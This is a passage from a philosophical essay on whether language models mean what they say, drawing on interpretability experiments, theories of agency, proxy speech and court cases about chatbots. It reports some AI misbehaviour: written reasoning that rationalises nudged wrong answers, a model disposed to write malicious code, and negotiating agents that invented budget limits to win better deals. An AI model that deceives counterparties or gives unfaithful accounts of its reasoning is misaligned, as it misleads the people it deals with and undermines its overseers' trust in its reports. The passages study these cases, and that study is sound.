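When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, it originally followed a line about moonlight with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after they inserted "green". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

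Other work supports the result. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits that resemble those in Haiku. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found planned rhymes in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, this method looks for the pattern of activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

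Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The model's internal pattern for "fight" was already present at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replaced it with the pattern for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

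So a model can have a state that comes before its words and shapes them. But Nadia's intention fixes a message that she could word in different ways, while the model's state fixes only a word and leaves the message open. A poet who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" may not yet know what she will say about rabbits. The patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were also both active before the second line began, so the model may have been closer to considering two options than to having chosen one.

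### Settling on a topic

Choosing a topic is more like choosing a message. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B. They sampled fifty answers from each to eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." For every request, the post-trained model's answers were concentrated on fewer topics. G. and Lindsey take this to show that the post-trained model commits to a topic before producing its first token.

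A strong preference could have the same effect. Someone who orders pizza on most evenings may still decide only when the waiter arrives. G. and Lindsey looked for an earlier commitment by making the model's answer to the open request begin with words like "Haggis is". The post-trained model then spread its probabilities over more next tokens than it did when the user had asked about haggis and the answer began with the same words. We would expect this if the words conflicted with a choice the model had already made. The base model showed the opposite effect, perhaps because the opening words narrowed down a question that was still undecided.

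If the model does settle on a topic, that choice can stay the same through some changes in wording, since the model can write many different answers about the same food. But choosing a topic is less than choosing a message, because someone can decide to talk about haggis without having decided whether to recommend it.

### Noticing the wrong word

Anthropic's best-known experiment on whether models notice unintended output comes from a study it first published in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a feature that lets developers write part of a chatbot's reply themselves:

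1. The model receives an ordinary sentence and a request to say which word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. He asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically apologises and calls it an accident.
4. He runs the conversation again, but this time inserts a pattern of activity associated with bread while the model is processing the original sentence. The model now often claims that it meant to say "bread", and makes up a reason why the word came to mind.

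The sentence and the word "bread" were the same both times, so the inserted pattern must have made the difference. The word's poor fit with the sentence can't explain why the model's answer changed. Lindsey ran the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Inserting the pattern for some other word didn't have the same effect, and neither did inserting the right pattern after the word had appeared. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

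This suggests the model checks a word against its own earlier state, much as Nadia can compare "Terminal 3" with what she meant to say. However, the task makes it hard to tell an intention from a passing thought. If someone asks you for the first word that comes to mind, having "bread" in mind and intending to say "bread" are almost the same thing. Asking the model for any word except the one it was thinking of would be more revealing.

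G. and Lindsey found a similar effect with topics. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer one of the open requests, then asked it whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. Just before it replied, they replaced its stored activations from that request with those from a request about one particular topic. If the model had freely chosen a different topic, it could then wrongly report that somebody else had written its opening words. They produced this error in all eight subjects they tried, though not always with the same timing.

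They could also produce the opposite error, making the model fail to recognise an inserted opening. In five subjects, the probability that the model would identify an inserted opening was originally between 56% and 99%. Once its stored activations matched the inserted topic, that probability fell below 1% in four of the subjects and to 16% in the fifth.

Lindsey worked on both studies, so they are not independent. G. and Lindsey tested some of their claims only on this one model, which was well behind the best available, and they used simple requests.

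In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the inserted concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms, with the best results when the model writes as a post-trained assistant.

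In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open-source models. They found that a model can detect that something unusual has happened even when it can't reliably identify the inserted concept. When it guesses wrongly, it tends to name something common and concrete, such as an apple. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) shows that developers can train a model to detect inserted thoughts, but warns that such a model may only be recognising patterns in its activations.

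A vague sense that something is unusual wouldn't let Nadia correct "Terminal 3" to "Terminal 2". But it also wouldn't explain why Opus 4.1 stopped apologising for "bread", because inserting the pattern for an unrelated word was just as unusual and didn't have that effect. The content of the earlier state seems to have mattered, at least in this experiment. Lindsey describes the abilities he found as highly unreliable, and none of the other three papers repeats the experiment with the disowned word on a wider range of models.

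### What models can report about themselves

People can usually say what they intend, so if models had intentions, we might expect them to be able to report the states that guide their words. Gurnee and colleagues show that models can report some of these states. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the Jacobian lens revealed the internal pattern for "soccer". When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

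They then split the model's representation of each concept into the patterns that the lens had identified, which made up only about 6–7% of it, and the remainder. When they replaced those patterns with the ones for another concept, that concept became one of the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did this in only 5%. The model's reports about what it was thinking of therefore depended mainly on a small part of its activity.

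The same part also helped the model reason. The model answered "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the pattern for "spider" appeared before it answered, although the question didn't mention spiders. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 similar questions, replacing the pattern this way produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

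But much of what shapes a model's words lies outside this part. In another test, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

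People are similar in some ways. Nadia can report that she wants to tell her brother about Terminal 2, but not how she put the words in the right order. The experiment challenges only the idea that the aims a model reports must be what produced its words.

The Jacobian lens can also pick up concepts that never appear in the output. In a model disposed to write malicious code, it revealed "secretly" and "trick". These concepts might be part of an aim to deceive, or the model might only be recognizing that the code is deceptive, as an honest programmer would when reading it. To tell which, we would have to show that representing them leads the model to write such code.

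The lens works only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it imperfect. They compare the states it reveals to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop that theory, discussed the study with Lindsey while it was in progress. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the results show neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

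### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but we can't rely on it to show their intentions, because a model's account of what it did can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. When someone asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. Anthropic's researchers found that it had used two processes at once, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

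The model gave that explanation after its answer. Reasoning written before an answer can also be a rationalisation, although it looks more promising. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models frequently wrote reasoning that justified those answers. *What's the plan?* cites later work that found this in newer reasoning models too. It also points out that a model must already be entertaining the suggested answer before it writes the justification. So the experiment is evidence both that written reasoning can be misleading and that a hidden state can precede the words and guide them.

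Written reasoning helps models solve harder problems, but perhaps not because they follow the steps they write. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model can perform better after training on steps that are invalid or even nonsensical. If a shopping list helped someone buy the right food even when it was gibberish, we would doubt that she was following what it said. The written sentence "I should tell the father the correct dose" is therefore better evidence of an intention if changing it also changes what the chatbot then tells him.

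### Modelling an intention and having one

A model could also represent an intention that isn't its own. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models learn to infer, at least roughly, the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's likely author, and that these representations then shape the text they produce. For example, to continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", a model has to predict what else someone who believes this is likely to say.

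Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of claims, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets even where they conflict. Each article lists ten claims by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A probe of the network's state partway through a new article identified the author's group with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in a state typical of the first group, 89% of the claims it produced matched that group's beliefs.

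Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network indicated whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by setting this unit to a high or low value. The network could recommend a product without having used it or having an opinion of it.

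Andreas doesn't think the encyclopedia network as a whole is an agent with communicative intentions, because its articles contradict one another. The network represents the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating.

A detective who works out that a suspect intends to flee represents that intention without having it. We can tell he doesn't have it because it doesn't guide his own actions: he makes no preparations to flee. But a language model's representation of an author's intention does guide what the model writes, so we can't use the same test to tell whether the model has the intention or only represents it.

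A base model imitating an author can be compared to an actor playing a poisoner. The actor's grasp of the poisoner's intentions guides every line he speaks, but he also has intentions of his own. He wants to give a good performance, and if another actor collapsed, he would stop acting and call for help. A base model seems to have no such intentions of its own. Also, a person usually forms a belief before putting it into words, whereas a base model can select the word "sentient" by chance and then imitate someone who would have written it.

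In post-training, developers train the model on one character's replies, often selecting them for what they achieve rather than how probable they are. G. and Lindsey suggest that this may move the model from simulating a character towards acting as that character. In their experiments, post-trained models continued their own text with much more confidence than text by other models, while base models showed no such difference. The effect was strongest when the post-trained models wrote as the default assistant.

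This makes the assistant's intentions more plausible as the model's own than those of a poisoner in a story. But a model could recognise its own writing without wanting anything. We would also need to know whether the assistant's aims override those of the other characters the model plays, as the actor's concern for his colleague overrides his part.

### Tracking what a listener believes

To have the communicative intentions that Grice's analysis requires, a model would need some grasp of what the user believes. Psychologists often test this ability in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, a girl puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves the ball to a box. Children who expect her to look in the basket understand that she believes something they know to be false.

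Millière and Buckner cite studies from 2024 by Michal Kosinski and by James Strachan and colleagues, in which models did well on tests of this kind. But they also cite work showing that small changes to a familiar puzzle can make a model fail. In one of Tomer Ullman's stories from 2023, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A model correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate, but it predicted the same when the bag was transparent. Newer models may handle such changes better, but the stories and their variations are now widely available, so a model could succeed partly because they were in its training data.

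These stories also test whether a model can track the beliefs of a character rather than those of the person it is addressing. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continues a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. If Pat is a physicist, she predicts that they will fall at the same rate. If she has never seen the experiment, she predicts that the ball will land first, and the model adds that she is wrong. A model could track Pat's beliefs in this way without using a user's beliefs to decide what to tell that user.

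A more direct test would use a conversation. Suppose a user mentions that she is going to Barcelona to see the Spanish capital, and the chatbot corrects her. Researchers could look for a state in the chatbot that represents her mistake and change it to represent her as already knowing that Madrid is the capital. If the chatbot no longer corrected her but still answered "Madrid" when she asked, we would have good evidence that it had corrected her because of what she believed.

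A chatbot could keep track of what a user believes without intending to inform her. It might do so only to agree with her, as a flatterer would. To tell the difference, we would have to see whether it uses the information to correct her false beliefs or to avoid upsetting her.

### Agents and their goals

Intentions usually belong to agents, and philosophers disagree about what makes something an agent. Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin (2025) counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose actions because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Butlin calls this sensitivity to the actions' "instrumental value". A thermostat fails this test because it doesn't learn which way of heating a room works better.

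Millière and Buckner think many systems built on language models arguably form intentions and act on them, especially if developers have trained them on human preferences or given them a memory. For example, if developers reward a model only when a program runs, training can strengthen an early step, such as reading the error message, because that step helps the model succeed later.

Butlin sets a higher standard for desires. A system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most AI agents fall short because designers specify their goals. It isn't clear how much that should count against them, since parents and employers give people goals too, and people make some of these their own. An agent that pursued a goal only while it was in the prompt would differ from one that had come to care about it across many situations.

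Leonard Dung (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. According to Millière and Buckner, he holds that language models are somewhat goal-directed but score low on autonomy, because they need prompts, and on efficacy, because they don't interact directly with the physical world. Millière and Buckner conclude that models are more like passive tools than actors who take the initiative.

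That fits a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but it fits the long-running agents of 2026 less well. A developer can ask such an agent to fix a program and leave it to work for hours. The agent reads files, tries a repair, runs the tests, finds that the repair broke something else and tries again. After the first instruction, most of what it responds to is the result of its own actions. It can also delete files, send emails and spend money without having a body.

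The fact that someone has to start an AI agent is only weak evidence that it lacks autonomy, because people also act on instructions. An assistant whose boss asks her to organise a conference makes hundreds of decisions that he never thought about. How much an instruction leaves open and how the system fills it in matter more than whether there was an instruction. The assistant still has more autonomy than most AI agents because, unlike them, she has a life outside the task and can put the conference aside to look after a sick child, or resign.

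### Goals without communicative intentions

Even strong evidence that an agent has goals doesn't show that it means anything by its words. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR attributed a motive to a group of AI agents after studying records of their actions. A motive can explain why agents took certain steps, but it doesn't show whether they intended anyone to understand their messages in a particular way.

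An agent can also use words without trying to tell anyone anything. For example, an agent trying to get a hotel room may find that typing "2" into a box on a website brings up the rooms it needs. It may then type "2" only because this works, as a rat presses a lever. Grice's man with the handkerchief also had a goal, and he planned to make the detective believe something without telling the detective anything.

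Suppose the agent emails the hotel, "We need a room for two nights," and the receptionist replies that she has reserved two rooms. If the agent answers, "One room, please, but for two nights," it has noticed that she misunderstood and has reworded its request. Something stayed the same when the wording changed, and the agent used it to detect the misunderstanding. This is closer to what Nadia does for her brother than planning a rhyme is. The email also works only if the receptionist recognises it as a request, so an agent that chose this method because requests work that way would come close to satisfying Grice's analysis.

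The agent could still produce one such exchange because it had learned which replies usually follow which emails. The evidence would be stronger if researchers found the state that represented the request, changed it from two nights to three, and saw the agent correct a receptionist who had booked only two. The experiments on rhymes, topics and disowned words show that researchers can carry out each part of such a test, but they concern what a model is about to write, not what someone else has understood.

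The standard may not have to be as high as Grice's. Nuhu Osman Attah argued in 2025 that the architecture of language models can support communicative intentions if we define them by what they do and drop Grice's more demanding assumptions. On this approach, the agent could intend to tell the receptionist about the two nights without thinking about her recognising its intention. It would be enough for one state to guide its choice of words, its check on whether she had understood and its attempt to correct any misunderstanding.

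## Who is responsible for what a chatbot says

Suppose a bank's computer prints a letter telling Mrs Hughes that her account is £40 overdrawn. Nobody at the bank knows about her overdraft. An employee wrote the standard text years ago, and software filled in her name and the amount. People would still naturally say that the bank told her, and if the figure is wrong, she will complain to the bank.

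Some philosophers think we should treat chatbots the same way. On their view, the people behind the machine are the real speakers, and the machine speaks for them. If that is right, somebody might mean what a chatbot says even if the chatbot has no intentions.

### How a designer's intentions could give words their meaning

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Each receives messages from the bank that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Each message is about one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank has either of them in mind. The father meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank set up its system to use the name as he did. The essay describes this as an intention that the bank and its customers share.

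The essay argues that ChatGPT's sentences also get their meaning from intentions, but from those of its designers, who intended it to give true and relevant answers and largely succeeded. A thermostat can similarly display a truth, such as "The temperature is 70.3 F", without intending anything, because somebody designed it to.

This might answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that only an intention could make a string of letters a sentence of English. Developers intend their chatbots to produce English, and perhaps that general intention is enough. But it can't settle what every word refers to, as Green's example of the name "Aristotle" showed. The bank at least has a record that links "Samuel" to one customer.

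The essay rejects Koch's view that a chatbot's names refer because the model learned them from people who were already using them. It claims that training treats texts only as data about word sequences, like counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. But counting "and" would not teach anyone that Madrid is in Spain, and the essay itself says that a trained model has implicitly internalised a conception of the world. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, though when the author asked why he should trust that account, ChatGPT replied that it was reproducing public documents, not examining its own states.

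### Speaking through a proxy

Even if designers' intentions make a chatbot's sentences true or false, we still need to know who is asserting them. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is what someone does with it, such as asserting, asking or promising. A machine can supply the content while a person or company supplies the force.

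Nickel points out that Google Maps can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, a route that perhaps no human had ever considered. The maker of a thermometer, by contrast, knows in advance what it will show at any temperature. Nickel therefore regards the route planner as an author of its directions, at least to a limited degree, because it works out an original message and adapts it to the evidence and the driver's needs.

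A machine's output can be insincere in a sense. Suppose a coffee company pays the engineers of a navigation system to send drivers past its shops while presenting these routes as the fastest. The system then gives false directions by design, not through a malfunction, but the deceptive purpose belongs to the people who arranged this.

Nickel uses an example to explain how responsibility can lie with someone other than the author. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour and leaves the details to her, because he doesn't know which brands the shop has. If someone later asks why she bought the flour, Bart is the one who should answer. When one party speaks on another's behalf under this kind of arrangement, Nickel calls it proxy speech. He thinks it would be absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion, so if anyone is responsible for its words,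 it must be a person or a company.

But Lisa knows what she is buying and means what she says to the shopkeeper. The example shows that Bart can answer for details he didn't choose, but it doesn't show that a proxy needs no mind.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, say more about what an artificial proxy would need, beginning with signals. An Amazonian tree frog's bright skin signals that the frog is poisonous, because the skin evolved to convey that information. A machine designed to convey what its sentences mean can signal with words in the same way, but this is not enough for it to assert or promise anything.

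Green and Michel think a speaker needs objectives to perform such acts, but not intentions of the kind Grice described. They prefer objectives partly because some intentions seem to involve consciousness. Suppose a robot contains the representation "Put the marble in the bowl". This counts as an objective if the robot treats it as a change to make in the world, can tell marbles from dice, and can infer that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup. Such a machine could act as a proxy for its creators, much as a spokeswoman can announce that the city council has approved a new bus station even if she voted against it.

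The proxy view therefore has two versions. In Nickel's version, a company could speak through a system that has no aims, provided the company takes responsibility for what the system says. Green and Michel's version would also require evidence about the system's internal states.

### Authorising words that nobody has read

The obvious objection, raised at the start, is that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's answer. Nobody there even knew the father had asked about his daughter's medicine, so it is hard to see how the company could have meant that the dose was 10 ml.

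Defenders of the proxy view can reply that a company can authorise speech it has not read. If a car manufacturer tells its press officer to answer journalists' questions, and she says that a factory will stay open, the manufacturer has said so, even if some of its directors didn't know beforehand what she would say. It authorised her to choose the words, so it can't disown them just because it didn't choose them itself.

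This is a good answer to the question of who is committed to the words, but it doesn't show that anyone meant them. The press officer understood the journalist's question and intended her to believe that the factory would stay open. If a machine with no intentions replaces the press officer, the manufacturer may still be committed to that claim, but nobody intended to communicate it. The manufacturer only intended people to believe whatever the machine tells them. Similarly, someone who signs a blank cheque can end up owing £500 without having meant to pay that amount.

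Authorisation also has limits. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares invites customers to treat the answers as its own, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot does not vouch for everything the chatbot writes. If a user asks for a speech arguing that the earth is flat, the developer isn't claiming that the earth is flat. If the user then delivers the speech as her own opinion, the claim is hers, just as Lee had to answer for the invented case in the brief.

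On the proxy view, the same model might speak for an airline in one conversation, for a user in another and for nobody in a third. We can ask who put the words to use without first deciding whether the speaker is the network, the persona or the conversation.

### Promises that nobody made

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harms caused by machines that learn. In one of his examples, a lift system in an office building learns from traffic how to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't predict or control what the lift would do, so it seems that nobody is responsible for the loss. Critics reply that some cases like this are accidents, and that we shouldn't expect to find anyone to blame.

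Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this reply doesn't work for speech because it is hard to understand a promise that binds nobody, even though an accident can be nobody's fault. Promises and assertions also create duties to particular people, as the engineer's promise to the mayor did.

Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that gradually learns its owner's habits. It promises to buy her a new product as soon as it is available, but never does. Amazon can check whether the program is working properly, but may be unable to explain why Alexa never placed the order. Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*. Alexa seems to have made a promise, but the owner apparently cannot properly hold either Alexa or anyone at Amazon to it.

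Löhr accepts that Amazon is responsible for some of what Alexa does. If an owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks holding Amazon responsible would be inappropriate, because it sold her a product that still has to learn.

That excuse seems too generous. A shop that chooses to let a trainee advise customers can't dismiss every complaint by saying he is still learning. Whether Amazon should answer for a mistake depends more on what it invited the owner to rely on and what was at stake than on whether it could predict the exact words.

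Löhr has a better example, in which Alexa gives the wrong time for a film and then says, "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." Amazon could improve the product or give the owner a refund, but neither would amount to keeping Alexa's promise to take more care. There are at least three ways to deal with such cases:

- *Hold the company to the promise.* This works when the company could do what the chatbot said, such as send a refund. It works less well when the promise concerns the chatbot's own attention or affection.
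- *Hold the chatbot to the promise.* Löhr prefers this option, which would require a broader notion of responsibility. The owner could demand that Alexa correct itself, and it might do so. But it couldn't compensate her, and we would still have to explain how it could own the norm it had broken.
- *Deny that anyone made a promise.* The words have the form of a promise, but they bind nobody, like the sleeper's promise to climb the Eiffel Tower.

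Löhr objects that the third option would leave us with no language for what chatbots do. But we already describe similar cases, such as a departures board that shows the wrong time. On Mallory's make-believe account, we could also say that Alexa made a promise, but only within a game.

The third option seems best for Alexa's promise to be more careful. The owner can still object that Amazon misled her if it designed Alexa to sound as though it could commit itself. That complaint is about the design and doesn't require anyone to have broken a promise.

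The second option also carries a risk. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, warn that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because people can then blame the models. They base this on a theory that agency is a status people attribute to one another in particular settings, rather than a property of an individual. The warning doesn't depend on the theory, because even if a chatbot really has goals, its owner can still be liable for its mistakes, just as an employer can be liable for an employee's.

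### Three court cases

Nickel foresaw that a company selling plane tickets through an automated system might try to disown agreements the system made by arguing that they didn't reflect the company's intentions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline made a similar argument about a statement by its chatbot.

Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website after his grandmother died. The chatbot there told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. Its answer linked to a page where the airline said it didn't give such reductions after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot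 was just part of the website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part against another. The airline had to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the chatbot's information was misleading, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. This did not require anyone to have intended anything by the chatbot's words. The tribunal did have to assume that the words meant something, or they could not have misled him.

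*Walters v. OpenAI* turned out differently. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included a false claim that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025.

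The court reasoned that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was even negligent, and that as a public figure he needed to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He also had not shown that he was entitled to damages.

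A state of mind did matter here, but it was OpenAI's knowledge or recklessness, not ChatGPT's intention. The judgement also doesn't imply that ChatGPT's sentence was meaningless, since Riehl could check it and find it false. The court asked whether a reader would take it as a factual claim about Walters, and another reader who hadn't seen the warnings might have.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her fourteen-year-old son took his own life. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the company's platform, Character.AI. The defendants argued that the American constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words produced by a language model should count as speech. She let most of the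 case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product, to the extent that they concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle before trial.

The negligence and product claims didn't require an intention to harm the boy. Free speech protection may require some kind of intention, because it might depend on whether a human being made an expressive choice. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this possibility in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media companies that use AI to decide which posts to remove. But "speech" is a legal category here, so a court could hold that a chatbot's sentences are not protected speech and still accept that they are in English and that some are false.

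### When the law needs somebody's state of mind

The courts in these cases avoided asking what the machine intended, but some legal claims depend on what a party knew or meant. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades between computer programs on a currency exchange. A fault had led to trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them. It argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that the other side must have recognised. The programs could not recognise anything, so the court asked what the programmer had known. It found that he had not known of any such mistake, and the exchange lost.

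That approach suited programs that did exactly what their programmers told them to do. It is less helpful with a language model, because the people who built it may never have thought about anything like the statement in dispute.

The legal scholars Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can treat an AI system's actions as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. They point out that courts already infer intentions from behaviour, attribute them to corporations and apply the objective test to contracts. American statutes also allow "electronic agents" to form contracts that no human has reviewed. Under these rules, the company's decision to use the system supplies whatever intention the contract needs.

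Gervais and Nay add that a company which gives an agent a broad task, such as negotiating the best price, takes the risk that the agent will do something unexpected. This is the legal version of the reply about the press officer. If the company leads customers to believe that a chatbot can make deals for it, it can't escape responsibility just by saying that the chatbot went too far.

They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

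1. how much the system does on its own initiative
2. whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
3. whether its design encourages people to rely on it
4. how difficult it is to explain what it did
5. how risky the setting is, for example because its users are children

The first two factors are at least evidence of purpose. The last two are reasons for making somebody responsible but not evidence of purpose, since a chatbot doesn't act more purposefully because its user is a child or because its developers can't explain its answer. Gervais and Nay accept this, since they don't claim the factors show what is going on inside a machine. They also expect the answer to depend on the type of case, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

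The researchers ran two experiments to test for the first two factors. In the first, an AI agent had to set up a web server while they introduced faults such as missing software and blocked permissions. The agent never switched to a different goal in 50 trials, but the researchers also counted giving up as keeping the goal, which makes the result less impressive. Still, when a command failed, the agent usually tried another method and rarely just repeated the command.

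In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and reached an agreement every time. They proposed terms that weren't in their instructions, and they invented budget limits and cost constraints to get a better deal. Gervais and Nay used Claude Code to generate, run and initially evaluate both experiments with little human guidance, so it would be good for other researchers to repeat them.

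The invented budget limits raise a problem that the three court cases did not. Suppose a human buyer lies to a seller about what her company can afford. If this amounts to fraud, her employer may be liable because *she* knew that what she said was false. If an AI agent tells the same lie, perhaps nobody at the company knew about it. A court could treat the agent's conduct as a knowing falsehood and attribute it to the company, or it could set fraud aside and ask whether the company was careless in using such an agent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe both strategies, which are to ascribe an intention and to apply a standard of reasonable behaviour.

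The second strategy avoids the question of what the machine meant, but it may let a company off too lightly if the law punishes fraud more severely than carelessness. The first gives the seller a stronger claim, but a court that adopts it is deciding to treat the company as if a person had lied for it, not discovering an intention in the machine.

Gervais and Nay oppose making AI systems legal persons. They compare the systems to animals, whose owners can be liable for the harm the animals do even though the law doesn't treat the animals as guilty. In criminal law, they would mostly look for recklessness in the people who release a system despite knowing it is dangerous. So even where they would call a machine's conduct intentional, they would still hold the person or company behind it responsible.

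### Whom people blame

Ordinary people are more willing than courts to blame the machine. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012), in *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?*, had 40 students each play a game with a robot called Robovie. The robot misjudged how well they had done, which cost them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie accountable to some extent. On average, they considered it more accountable than a vending machine but less so than a human.

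In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer found that people were about as willing to say that a robot had lied as that a person had. They also ascribed an intention to deceive to the robot and blamed it to a similar extent. This suggests that people don't reserve the word "lie" for human speakers. But they were judging a story, and describing a robot as saying something that contradicts its information already encourages readers to think of it as having beliefs.

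People sometimes blame a machine without thinking it has a mind. Gabriel Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people in two studies for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, even though they didn't think the agents had the mental states that usually justify punishment. They also doubted that the punishment would deter anything or give anyone what they deserved. Some of this blame may therefore be a way of venting anger, like kicking a car that won't start.

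Blaming a machine can also reduce the blame placed on a person. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung, in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), studied people who messaged each other using AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person. Timaite and Castelle worry about this effect, although here it protected another user rather than a company.

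These experiments show that people often talk and react as if machines meant what they said, but they don't show that the machines did mean it, any more than a driver's anger at his car shows that the car was being stubborn. The courts in *Moffatt* and *Walters* decided their cases without treating the machine as a speaker who meant something. They needed only the ordinary meaning of the words, what a reader could reasonably make of them, and what the company had done or known. If Mrs Hughes's bank replaced its form letters with a chatbot, she could complain about a wrong figure as she did before, and the bank could correct it without anyone deciding whether the chatbot had meant it.
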